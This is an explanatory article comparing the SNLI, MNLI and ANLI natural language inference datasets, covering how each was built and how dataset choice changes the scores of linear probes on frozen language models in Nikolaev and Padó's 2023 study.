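# How dataset choice shapes what natural language inference probes measure: SNLI, MNLI and ANLI compared

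## What is natural language inference, and what does a probe measure?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use it, among other things, to test how much of a sentence's meaning is present in the numbers a language model computes from it. The results depend heavily on the dataset. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) tested a range of language models without retraining them. The best scored above 90% on the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and its multi-genre successor (MNLI). On a third dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), the same kinds of model scored between about 50% and 70%, where random guessing would score 50%.

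### The task and its labels

An NLI example consists of a premise, which is the given text, and a hypothesis, which is a statement that someone judges against the premise. Take the premise "The bakery on Mill Street sold out of bread before noon." The hypothesis "The bakery sold some bread" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Nobody bought anything at the bakery that day" conflicts with it, so the label is contradiction. "The baker had made less bread than usual" might explain why the bread sold out, but the premise doesn't establish whether it is true, so the label is neutral.

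*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced MNLI, defines the labels in much the same way. An entailed hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, a contradicted one is necessarily false or inappropriate, and a neutral one is neither. The order of the two sentences matters. Swapping the premise and the first hypothesis above changes the label from entailment to neutral, because a bakery that sold some bread did not necessarily sell out.

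In practice, annotators have usually applied a looser standard than "necessarily" suggests. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) contrasts the task with the strict definition in linguistics, under which A entails B only if B is true in every situation in which A is true. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (PASCAL, 2005) describes an early shared test of the task, run by a European research network. The organisers told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable, even if not certain. One premise described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as true, although he could in theory have died of his wounds the following year.

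The older literature calls the task recognising textual entailment, or RTE. Poliak prefers that name, but many authors treat the two as synonyms.

### Why researchers took entailment as a test of meaning

Poliak starts the history with FraCaS, a set of about 350 problems that linguists wrote by hand between 1993 and 1996. They sorted the problems by linguistic phenomenon, such as plurals, ellipsis and comparatives, and the possible answers were yes, no and don't know. FraCaS was a test suite like those engineers use, and it was far too small to train a model on.

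The organisers of the 2005 test, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, had a more practical aim. They observed that people can express one meaning in many ways, which creates the same difficulty for many language programs. A program that has to answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?" must recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory contains the answer. A program that summarises several documents must leave out any sentence that follows from the others. They proposed in PASCAL's volume that entailment could serve as a generic task for comparing methods that different groups had built for different applications.

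When Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, they wanted to know whether the vectors that neural networks learn can represent the meaning of a sentence. They argued that nearly all questions about meaning in language reduce to questions of entailment and contradiction in context. This is plausible, since someone who understands the sentence about the bakery knows roughly what follows from it and what it rules out. It would be odd to say a program had captured the meaning if it could not tell these apart.

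Translation and question answering also require understanding, but Williams and colleagues argued that a system can fail at them for unrelated reasons, such as trouble with memory access or with producing structured output. In NLI, the output is one label from a small set, so in their view the only hard problem left is extracting a good representation of what the sentences mean.

In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) built a competition on that reasoning. Entrants had to turn each sentence into a fixed-length vector, and the rules barred any mechanism that passed information between the two sentences during encoding. The organisers wanted to compare how systems represent sentences, but the stronger systems of the day differed largely in how they aligned the words of one sentence with those of the other. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations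 from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) instead used NLI to train a sentence encoder. They trained it on SNLI and then tested its vectors on twelve other tasks.

Bowman and Williams and their colleagues were reasoning about the task in the abstract, but a dataset is a finite set of examples that particular people wrote under particular instructions. Their argument doesn't rule out getting those examples right without understanding both sentences.

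NLI is no longer among the main benchmarks reported for new language models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's reported an NLI score.

### From a text to a single vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, a mechanism called attention, so the vector for "bread" comes to reflect the sentence around it. Google's BERT large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, while Meta's OPT 30B has 48 layers and vectors of 7,168. A representation is the vector or vectors that a model computes for a text at a given layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing, Belinkov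 (2021) writes the representation of text *x* at layer *l* of model *f* as *f*ₗ(*x*).

In an encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, each token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it. Developers train BERT to predict hidden words from the rest of a text. In a decoder model, such as GPT-2, OPT or Llama, each token can draw only on earlier ones, and the training task is to predict the next word. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the direction of attention and the training objective. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, use an encoder for the input and a decoder to produce the output. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers first designed them for jobs like translation, where the input and output are distinct texts.

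All of these models produce one vector per token, but two sentences are much easier to compare when each has a single vector. Pooling reduces a text's token vectors to one. If a text has *T* tokens with vectors *h*₁ to *h*_T, mean pooling takes their average, (*h*₁ + … + *h*_T)/*T*, and last-token pooling keeps only *h*_T.

Averaging the token vectors is standard practice for encoders, but the choice is harder for decoders. In "The dog slept", a decoder's vector for "The" cannot be influenced by "dog" or "slept", and only the vector for "slept" draws on the whole sentence. *MEXA* (2024) gives this as a reason against plain averaging, which would tilt the result towards the opening words. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) favours averaging because compressing a whole text into its last token's vector creates a bottleneck. Last-token vectors get worse as the text gets longer, while averages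 degrade less. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) varied only the pooling rule for three decoder models, keeping the texts, layers and rest of the procedure constant, and found that the scores of linear probes changed as a result.

Nikolaev and Padó averaged the token vectors for encoders and for the encoder half of T5, but used the last token's vector for decoders, so their comparison of encoders with decoders is partly a comparison of pooling rules. Within any one model, the rule was the same on all three datasets, so pooling can help explain the drop on ANLI only if it damages some kinds of premise, such as long ones, more than others.

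### What a probe is

A probe is a small function that researchers train to predict a property from the representations of a frozen model, a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. In Belinkov's notation, the probe *g* takes the representation *f*ₗ(*x*) and predicts a property *z*. For NLI, *z* is the label of a pair.

The researcher runs every premise and hypothesis through the model, stores the vectors from one layer, fits the probe on labelled training pairs, and scores it on held-out pairs. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the model the property is easiest to read. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, applied this method to the encoders of four translation systems to find out what they learn about paraphrase, pronouns and the roles that people and things play in an event. Their main probe was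 a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vectors by a learned weight and adds up the results. Nikolaev and Padó's probe is a single matrix, which they fitted separately for each model and layer.

Probes are kept small so that a high score reflects the representation being probed rather than what the probe itself has learned. SNLI has 550,000 training pairs, and a large network trained on all of them could learn a good deal about inference from little more than the identity of the words. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this as a standard worry about large probes. Another worry is memorisation. Belinkov describes a check in which John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned labels at random, so that a probe could do well only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones. With more complex probes the difference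 was often small, which suggests that part of their accuracy on real labels also came from memorisation.

Some researchers reject the preference for small probes. In work that Belinkov reviews, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That is right if the question is whether the information is there at all. This question is not very interesting for NLI, since the raw text already contains whatever a human reader needs to choose the label. Researchers usually want to know whether the model has processed the text into a form from which a simple function can predict the label.

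Belinkov also points out that a probe's score depends on the probe *g*, the model *f*, the model's training data, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. But people tend to quote the score as a fact about *f*. When Nikolaev and Padó kept the model and probe design fixed and changed only the probe's dataset, the score fell by more than twenty points.

Fine-tuning and prompting are more familiar ways of testing a model on NLI. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled pairs and changes its weights, so the score reflects both its earlier training and what it learned from the new examples. Prompting changes no weights and trains no probe. The researcher puts the premise, the hypothesis and a question into ordinary text and looks at what the model predicts next. Madaan and colleagues, for example, presented the labels as lettered options, sometimes after a few solved examples,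 and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Such a score also depends on how well the model handles multiple-choice questions. Scores from the three methods should not be ranked together, and Nikolaev and Padó warn against comparing their numbers with results on the original tasks.

### Separate and joint encoding

A model can encode the premise and hypothesis separately or together. In separate encoding, the model processes the premise, "The bakery on Mill Street sold out of bread before noon", and produces a vector *u*. In a separate run, it processes the hypothesis, "Nobody bought anything at the bakery that day", and produces *v*. The hypothesis has no influence on *u*, so *u* has to contain any information that a hypothesis might depend on, such as the place, the goods and the time of day. The probe has to do all the comparison between the two sentences.

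Under joint encoding, the model receives both sentences as one input. The vector for "Nobody" can now draw on "sold out" in the premise, and the model's layers can detect the conflict before a probe is applied. In an encoder, the words of each sentence can draw on the other sentence, while in a decoder with the premise first, only the words of the hypothesis can do so. Prompting is inherently joint. SNLI's creators, the 2017 competition, and Nikolaev and Padó all used separate encoding to find out what the vector of a single sentence contains.

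Because the premise and hypothesis are encoded separately, the form of the probe matters. Poliak and colleagues joined *u* and *v* end to end and gave the result to their linear classifier. Such a classifier adds a contribution from the premise to one from the hypothesis, and a given hypothesis contributes the same amount whatever the premise is, so the classifier cannot compare the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues also supplied the element-by-element product and absolute difference of *u* and *v*, whose values depend on how the two vectors match. Nikolaev and Padó built the comparison into the probe, which measures how close the two vectors are after the matrix has transformed them.

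### What guessing scores

Random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally common labels and half the time with two. Labels are rarely perfectly balanced, so a slightly stricter baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Williams and colleagues report that this is between 34% and 37% for SNLI and MNLI. Nikolaev and Padó left out the neutral pairs, so the baseline in their experiments is 50%.

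Some studies merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailed". Although only two labels remain, a program that always answers "not entailed" is right about two times in three, rather than half the time. Bowman and colleagues report 66% for this two-label version of SNLI.

Accuracies from these set-ups are easier to compare when rescaled to account for chance. For an accuracy *a* and a chance level *c*, the rescaled score is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40 with two balanced labels and 0.55 with three.

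## How were SNLI, MNLI and ANLI made?

SNLI and MNLI were made with nearly the same procedure but from different texts. ANLI differs in both texts and procedure, so a lower score on ANLI could come from its longer passages, the way people wrote and selected its examples, or both.

### SNLI: three hypotheses for each caption

Bowman and colleagues took SNLI's premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowdworkers had written for about 30,000 photographs. The workers hadn't taken the photographs, so they tended to describe what was visible.

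Photo captions made it easier to decide whether two sentences refer to the same event. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both are about the same event, but the label should be neutral if they might be about different boats. Neither assumption works well for sentences in general. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find almost no contradictions, while those who always assume one would have to say that a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about someone's lunch. When both sentences describe one photograph, annotators can naturally assume that they are about the same scene.

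Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a photo's caption but not the photo. They had to write one alternative caption that was "definitely a true description of the photo", one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. They could use the caption and their general knowledge. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). In one pair from the dataset, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

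This procedure gives each caption one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are about equally common and the premise alone gives no clue to the answer. Workers had no reason to make the pairs difficult, and Bowman and colleagues observed that they wrote only about as much as they needed to settle the label. Hypotheses averaged 8.3 tokens, compared with 14.1 for premises. Other researchers later found that a classifier could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

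About 2,500 people wrote hypotheses. About a tenth of the pairs then received four more labels each from a pool of roughly 30 trusted workers. If at least three of the five labels agreed, including the writer's own, that label became the gold label, which researchers treat as correct when they score a system. About 2% of the checked pairs had no majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments. The checked pairs include all 10,000 development and 10,000 test examples, but most of the 550,152 training pairs have only the label their writer intended.

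### MNLI: the same procedure on ten genres

Williams and colleagues thought SNLI was too easy because captions describe concrete visual scenes. A caption rarely reports what somebody believed, what might happen or what failed to happen. Nie, Williams and colleagues later compared the datasets' vocabulary in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the paper that introduced ANLI. Fewer than 1% of SNLI's premises contained a negation, and fewer than 1% contained a modal verb such as "must" or "can". In MNLI, both figures were between 12% and 18%.

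MNLI's premises come from ten genres of American English. Nine are from an existing collection, the Open American National Corpus:

- government documents
- articles from the magazine *Slate*
- telephone conversations
- travel guides
- the official report on the September 11 attacks
- face-to-face conversations
- fundraising letters
- non-fiction books from Oxford University Press
- *Verbatim*, a magazine about language

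The tenth genre is fiction, taken from eight works by writers including Agatha Christie and Isaac Asimov. The researchers removed very short sentences and material such as formulae and bibliographic references, but made few other changes.

A group of 387 workers again wrote three hypotheses per premise. The prompt for non-fiction asked for one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The researchers wrote separate prompts for speech, for fiction and letters, and for the September 11 report. The non-fiction prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis took a sentence about a magazine's annual technology awards and added that the magazine also gives a cash prize to the best-dressed agent. A worker could copy this approach without much thought by repeating part of the premise and adding something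 it didn't mention.

One of the real pairs, from *Slate*, has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The gold label is neutral. A lacto-vegetarian eats dairy products, but a love of cheese need not be the reason.

Four more workers labelled each development and test pair to check its label, as in SNLI. Williams and colleagues also labelled 1% of these pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs.

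MNLI's main novelty was how Williams and colleagues divided the data to test whether systems could handle kinds of text they hadn't trained on. The development and test sets each contain 2,000 examples from every genre, but the 392,702 training examples come from only five: fiction, government, *Slate*, telephone and travel. The half of the test set that comes from these genres is called matched, and the half from the other five is called mismatched.

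The unfamiliar genres were no harder. ESIM, a neural network that aligns the words of the two sentences, scored between 67.9% and 74.8% on the five training genres and between 71.2% and 74.7% on the others. On SNLI it scored 86.7%, more than 14 points above its overall MNLI score of 72.2%. MNLI's smaller training set may account for some of this difference. But since the two datasets were collected in such similar ways, the main cause is probably the change from captions to more varied text.

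### ANLI: writing hypotheses against a model

By 2019, a BERT-Large model trained on both datasets scored 91.3% on SNLI and about 87% on MNLI. Nie and colleagues doubted that such scores reflected how good models really were, and set out to collect examples that the best models of the time would get wrong. They called their procedure HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training).

Each worker received a passage and a single target label. One passage was a news report about a biker who had left the road and hit a lamppost, and the target was entailment. The worker wrote the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary." A model then predicted the label, and the worker saw the probability it gave each of the three labels. The model predicted neutral, so the worker had fooled it, and explained why the answer should have been entailment: "Lampposts don't typically move."

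When the model predicted the target label, the worker had to write another hypothesis for the same passage and label, until the model made an error or the worker ran out of tries (five in round 1 and ten in later rounds). Workers earned a bonus for every error that other people confirmed, and the standard payment rose as the rounds became harder.

When the model's prediction differed from the target label, two other people labelled the pair, because the prediction could still be right if the worker's hypothesis didn't fit the target. If they disagreed, a third person labelled it too. If two of them agreed with the worker, the pair counted as a verified error. If two agreed on a different label, that label replaced the worker's. The researchers discarded pairs on which no two verifiers agreed.

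After each round, Nie and colleagues trained stronger models on the new examples and existing datasets, then used these models as the adversaries in the next round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Adversary's NLI training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
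| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and five other kinds of text |
| Number of passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Errors before verification | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Tries per verified example, mean / median | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 |

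FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. The ensembles consisted of several RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points. At each turn, a randomly chosen model made the prediction, which made it harder for workers to exploit the quirks of any single model.

The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters, taken from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. For round 3, Nie and colleagues added news, fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to guides from WikiHow, and passages from one of the older RTE tests.

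The rate of verified errors more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, and workers needed nearly twice as many tries. The passages came from the same source in both rounds, so the stronger adversary probably explains these changes. In round 3 the rate rose slightly overall, but on Wikipedia passages it fell again, to 6.92%. This suggests that the adversary had improved on familiar text but was easier to fool on the new kinds of text.

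Nie and colleagues trained every adversary specifically for NLI, and each model took the passage and hypothesis together as input. Nikolaev and Padó's probes instead use frozen models that encode the two separately. The models that got ANLI's examples wrong were therefore rather different from the ones Nikolaev and Padó probe.

### Training examples and test examples

ANLI's development and test sets contain only examples that the adversary model got wrong and whose labels verifiers confirmed. The round 1 adversary, BERT-Large, therefore gets every example in that round's test set wrong. The training set also includes the many examples that the adversary got right and those on which verifiers overruled the writer.

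Verified errors make up only a small part of the training data, roughly 6%. Over the three rounds, 9.52% of examples were verified errors. At that rate, the roughly 169,000 examples in the finished dataset would include about 16,000 verified errors. The development and test sets contain 6,400 of them, which leaves around 10,000 for the training set of 162,865. This estimate is uncertain because the published rate may also count examples that the researchers discarded.

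A probe trained on ANLI therefore learns mostly from pairs that an adversary model classified correctly, but is tested only on pairs that one misclassified. SNLI and MNLI have no such mismatch, because no model influenced how their examples were split into training and test sets. Nie and colleagues found that the difference also matters for ordinary training. When they trained models on equal amounts of either verified errors or unverified examples, the verified errors were much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance.

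The unverified labels may still be correct. Most SNLI and MNLI training labels were also assigned only by the writer, and in ANLI the adversary model's prediction at least matched the writer's label. These examples may be too easy to teach a model much that helps on the test set.

ANLI's test set includes examples from workers who wrote none of the training examples, so a model can't rely on having learned their habits. Nie and colleagues described the effect on scores as negligible, but a RoBERTa model that they trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the part written by these workers.

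ANLI's test labels are almost evenly split, but 42% of its training examples are neutral, 32% are entailments and 26% are contradictions. A researcher who leaves out the neutral pairs, as Nikolaev and Padó did, has at most 94,076 training pairs and 2,132 test pairs. The same cut leaves about 367,000 training pairs in SNLI.

### The three datasets side by side

| | SNLI | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
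| Source of premises | Photo captions | Ten written and spoken genres | Wikipedia; five other kinds of text added in round 3 |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 tokens | 22.3 tokens | 55.6 words |
| Training examples | 550,152 | 392,702 | 162,865 |
| Development / test examples | 10,000 / 10,000 | 20,000 / 20,000 | 3,200 / 3,200 |
| Writer's instructions | Write one true, one possibly true and one false caption | Write one correct, one possibly correct and one incorrect sentence | Write a hypothesis that fits a given label but that the model gets wrong |
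| Feedback from a model | None | None | Label probabilities after each try |
| Checking | Four more labels for all development and test pairs and some training pairs | Four more labels for all development and test pairs | Two or three more labels for pairs the model got wrong |

The premise lengths in the table were counted in different ways. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, used the same method for both MNLI and ANLI and found that premises averaged 19.5 words in MNLI and 55.6 in ANLI. ANLI's premises are nearly three times as long, but its hypotheses are almost the same length as MNLI's, averaging 10.3 words against 10.4. Under separate encoding, a single vector has to hold all the extra detail in an ANLI premise.

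ANLI also reuses its passages more. Its roughly 169,000 examples draw on 10,776 passages, about 16 examples per passage, whereas an MNLI premise typically appears in three examples.

Researchers still use SNLI and ANLI as opposite ends of a range. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, converted premises and hypotheses into lists of simple facts and trained a language model to predict the label from those lists. The model was 1.9 points less accurate on SNLI and 9 to 14 points less accurate on ANLI than the same model trained on the original text. They argue that the conversion loses the details that ANLI's hypotheses depend on, such as dates, numbers and comparisons.

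This is plausible, but SNLI and ANLI differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. ANLI's premises are longer and come from other genres, its writers had a different goal, and its test set contains only examples that a model got wrong. Comparing SNLI with MNLI is closer to a controlled test because they differ mainly in their text. No two of the three datasets differ only in whether a model helped select the examples.

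### What kinds of inference ANLI contains

Nie and colleagues tagged 500 development examples from each round by the kind of inference involved. Williams, Thrush and Kiela extended this to all 3,200 development examples, using a finer scheme of 40 tags under a few main headings. One expert with a decade of linguistics training spent several hundred hours on the tagging. The expert applied a tag only when a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label, and many examples received more than one tag.

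The numerical tag covers dates, ages and counting. For example, a passage that gives a football coach's age as 63 is paired with the hypothesis that he is under 60. Basic inferences include negation, comparison and relations between word meanings. Reference covers working out who or what a name or pronoun refers to. Tricky examples involve rearranged syntax, implied meanings or wordplay, as in the hypothesis "Raw is not an anagram of war", which a worker wrote for a passage about wrestling. Reasoning covers judgements of plausibility and outside knowledge, such as the fact that lampposts stay still.

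| Share of development examples with each tag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The tags involve a good deal of judgement. In the 2022 version of their paper, Williams, Thrush and Kiela report that a second expert re-tagged 300 of the examples. On average, the two experts agreed 72% of the time on whether a main tag applied, where 50% would be chance. They agreed 89% of the time on numerical inference but only 59% on reasoning, the most common tag.

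The change of text explains the sharp fall in numerical examples in round 3 better than the idea that the adversary had learned to handle numbers. Williams, Thrush and Kiela suggest such learning as a possible reason for the smaller fall in round 2. Numerical inference occurs in 39.7% of all the Wikipedia examples, compared with 17.2% for news and 3.5% for fiction. Together with the figures for rounds 1 and 2, this implies that about 40% of round 3's Wikipedia examples were numerical, which is no lower than before. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and workers kept using them.

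SNLI's instructions invited workers to use what they knew about the world, and some ANLI labels also depend on facts that appear in neither the passage nor the hypothesis. One ANLI hypothesis gives the ages of two films called *Toolbox Murders* as 41 and 15. The passage dates them to 1978 and 2004, so the entailment label was correct only because the worker wrote the hypothesis in 2019.

Leaving out the neutral pairs also changes the mix of inferences. At least 90% of the neutral examples in each round have the reasoning tag, probably because deciding that something is merely possible requires judging how plausible it is. Among the entailments and contradictions, the share is between 41% and 51%. Numerical inference is more common in this smaller set, appearing in about half of the examples in round 1, 46% in round 2 and 23% in round 3.

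## How do the same frozen models score on the three datasets?

Nikolaev and Padó appear to have made the only direct comparison of the three datasets, presented at a workshop on analysing neural networks in December 2023. Scores were lower on ANLI, but it is hard to say exactly how much lower, because one of their two ANLI test sets has only 117 items and the scores they highlight are the best of many runs.

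### Models and training

The NLI experiments cover twenty models. Six are encoders: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ELECTRA is trained to spot words that another network has swapped into a text. Five are T5 models from the T5-efficient series. The other nine are decoders: six OPT models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network) and three Llama models with 3, 7 and 13 billion. The Llama models are OpenLM Research's open reproductions of Meta's originals. Some combinations of model and dataset are missing because running large models over hundreds of thousands of sentences takes a lot of computation.

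Each model encoded premises and hypotheses separately. The probe is a matrix *M* that turns a vector of *d* numbers into a vector of *k* numbers, each a weighted sum of the original *d*. Nikolaev and Padó tried ten values of *k*, the powers of two from 2 to 512 and *d* itself. A probe that works with a small *k* needs only a few directions in the model's vectors.

They trained a separate matrix for every combination of model, layer and *k*. They trained each one on five passes through the data and kept the version that did best on the development set. OPT 30B has 48 layers, plus the vectors that enter the first layer, so a full search for that model requires about 490 matrices for each dataset and type of probe.

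### The triplet probe

A triplet consists of a premise, a hypothesis that it entails and a hypothesis that it contradicts. If *p*, *e* and *c* are the vectors that the model computes for these three texts, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise, is

max(0, ‖*Mp* − *Me*‖ − ‖*Mp* − *Mc*‖).

*Mp* is the premise vector multiplied by *M*, and ‖*x*‖ is the ordinary length of a vector *x*. ‖*Mp* − *Me*‖ is therefore the distance between the premise and the entailed hypothesis. When the premise is nearer to the entailed hypothesis than to the contradicted one, the difference is negative and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which the contradicted hypothesis is nearer.

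Suppose a model's vectors have just three numbers, with *p* = (1, 2, 5), *e* = (2, 2, 0) and *c* = (4, 6, 5). The distance from *p* to *e* is √26, or about 5.1, and the distance from *p* to *c* is 5, so the premise is slightly nearer to the contradiction in the raw vectors. Now let *M* discard the third number. The projected vectors are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 6), so the distance from *p* to *e* is 1, the distance from *p* to *c* is still 5, and the loss is max(0, 1 − 5) = 0. The third number might reflect something like sentence length, which *M* can learn to discard.

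On the test set, a triplet counts as correct if the entailed hypothesis is the nearer one. (The paper prints the inequality for this rule the wrong way round, which would count every error as a success.) The probe therefore only has to rank two hypotheses for the same premise, without deciding how near a hypothesis must be to count as entailed.

### The cosine probe

The cosine probe labels one pair at a time. For a premise *p* and a hypothesis *h*, it computes the cosine of the angle between the projected vectors:

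cos(*Mp*, *Mh*) = (*Mp* · *Mh*) / (‖*Mp*‖ ‖*Mh*‖).

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is (1 − cos)² for an entailed pair and (−1 − cos)² for a contradicted one, so training moves the cosine towards 1 for entailed pairs and towards −1 for contradicted pairs. At test time, a positive cosine counts as entailment and anything else counts as contradiction.

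With the projected vectors from the last example, the cosine between the premise and the entailed hypothesis is 6/√40, or about 0.95, so the loss is 0.003 and the probe labels the pair correctly. The cosine between the premise and the contradicted hypothesis is 16/√260, or about 0.99, so the loss is 3.97 and the probe wrongly labels the pair as an entailment. A projection that ranks the triplet perfectly can therefore fail on one of its pairs. The probe can label both pairs correctly only if *M* projects the contradicted hypothesis more than 90 degrees away from the premise.

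This is difficult because a sentence and its contradiction usually share a topic and most of their words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared sentences with their negated versions in a range of models built to produce text vectors, and always found a similarity between 0.6 and 1. Nikolaev and Padó probed different models, but if those models' vectors behave similarly, the cosine rule without a good projection would label nearly every negated sentence as entailed.

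The cosine probe can use more of the data because it takes pairs, which need a premise with either an entailed or a contradicted hypothesis, rather than triplets, which need a premise with both.

### The best scores

The table gives the three best model types in each setting, as Nikolaev and Padó report them. Guessing would score 0.5 throughout.

| Dataset | Triplet probe | Cosine probe |
|---|---|---|
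| SNLI | ELECTRA large 0.939; RoBERTa large 0.935; OPT 6.7B 0.929 | OPT 30B 0.773; Llama 7B 0.764; RoBERTa large 0.743 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa large 0.914; OPT 30B 0.908; ELECTRA large 0.902 | OPT 30B 0.860; Llama 13B 0.856; ELECTRA large 0.821 |
| ANLI | OPT 30B 0.701; Llama 3B 0.675; ELECTRA large 0.658 | Llama 13B 0.613; OPT 30B 0.609; ELECTRA large 0.561 |

ANLI is the hardest dataset for both probes. SNLI is the easiest with the triplet probe but clearly harder than MNLI with the cosine probe. Nikolaev and Padó describe SNLI and MNLI as almost solved, which fits the triplet scores, but the best cosine scores are lower by 16.6 points on SNLI, 5.4 on MNLI and 8.8 on ANLI.

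Nikolaev and Padó don't explain why scores drop so much on SNLI. A small part of the drop may come from pairs that should not have been in the test set. According to *Natural Language Inference and the Dataset*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, 3,219 of SNLI's test pairs are neutral. Subtracting these from the full 10,000 leaves 6,781, exactly the number of pairs in the cosine test set, so that set seems to include the 176 pairs on which annotators reached no majority. Hugging Face, where they got the data, tells users to filter these pairs out. But even if the best probe got all 176 wrong, removing them would raise its score only from 0.773 to 0.794.

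The restrictive form of the cosine probe is a better candidate. *Focus On Facts* (2026) also encoded SNLI's premises and hypotheses separately, as vectors *u* and *v*, but gave ordinary classifiers both vectors and their absolute difference |*u* − *v*|. With fewer than 10,000 training pairs, accuracy at distinguishing entailment from contradiction was 87%, ten points above the best cosine probe. The vectors came from a different model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that separate vectors can hold much of the information needed to label individual SNLI pairs, even when a fixed cosine threshold fails to extract it. Adding the neutral pairs made the task harder and reduced accuracy to 71%.

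### Patterns across models and layers

The T5 models did worst on ANLI. Nikolaev and Padó report that none of the five beat chance with either probe, although they were only slightly behind the other models on SNLI's triplets. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA occasionally reached about 0.6 on ANLI's triplets but were close to chance with the cosine probe. The Llama and OPT models consistently scored above 0.6 with both probes.

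The architectures score nearly the same on SNLI and MNLI triplets. ELECTRA beats OPT 6.7B by one percentage point on SNLI. With the cosine probe, the decoders score best on every dataset.

The best layer for probing also varies. On SNLI triplets, the encoders reach about 0.93 in their lower layers, then stay level or, in ELECTRA's case, decline. Decoders reach similar scores only in their upper layers. On MNLI triplets, encoders do best in the middle layers, while T5 and the decoders peak in higher layers with slightly lower scores. Llama models generally peak in the middle layers. Scores for the larger OPT models dip between the early and late layers and are highest near the end.

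Scores on SNLI peak in the lower layers, where a token's vector contains less information from the rest of the sentence. The average of such vectors is closer to a list of the sentence's words. If that average is enough to score 93%, many SNLI triplets may require little more than knowing which words go together. Nikolaev and Padó say lexical effects are important but don't measure them.

The two probes need different projection sizes. With the triplet probe, all model types need at least 128 dimensions to reach their best scores on SNLI and MNLI. With the cosine probe, no model benefits from more than 16. The number of useful dimensions therefore depends partly on the probe's loss, not only on the representations. ANLI shows no clear pattern, except that OPT 30B seems to improve steadily beyond 128 dimensions.

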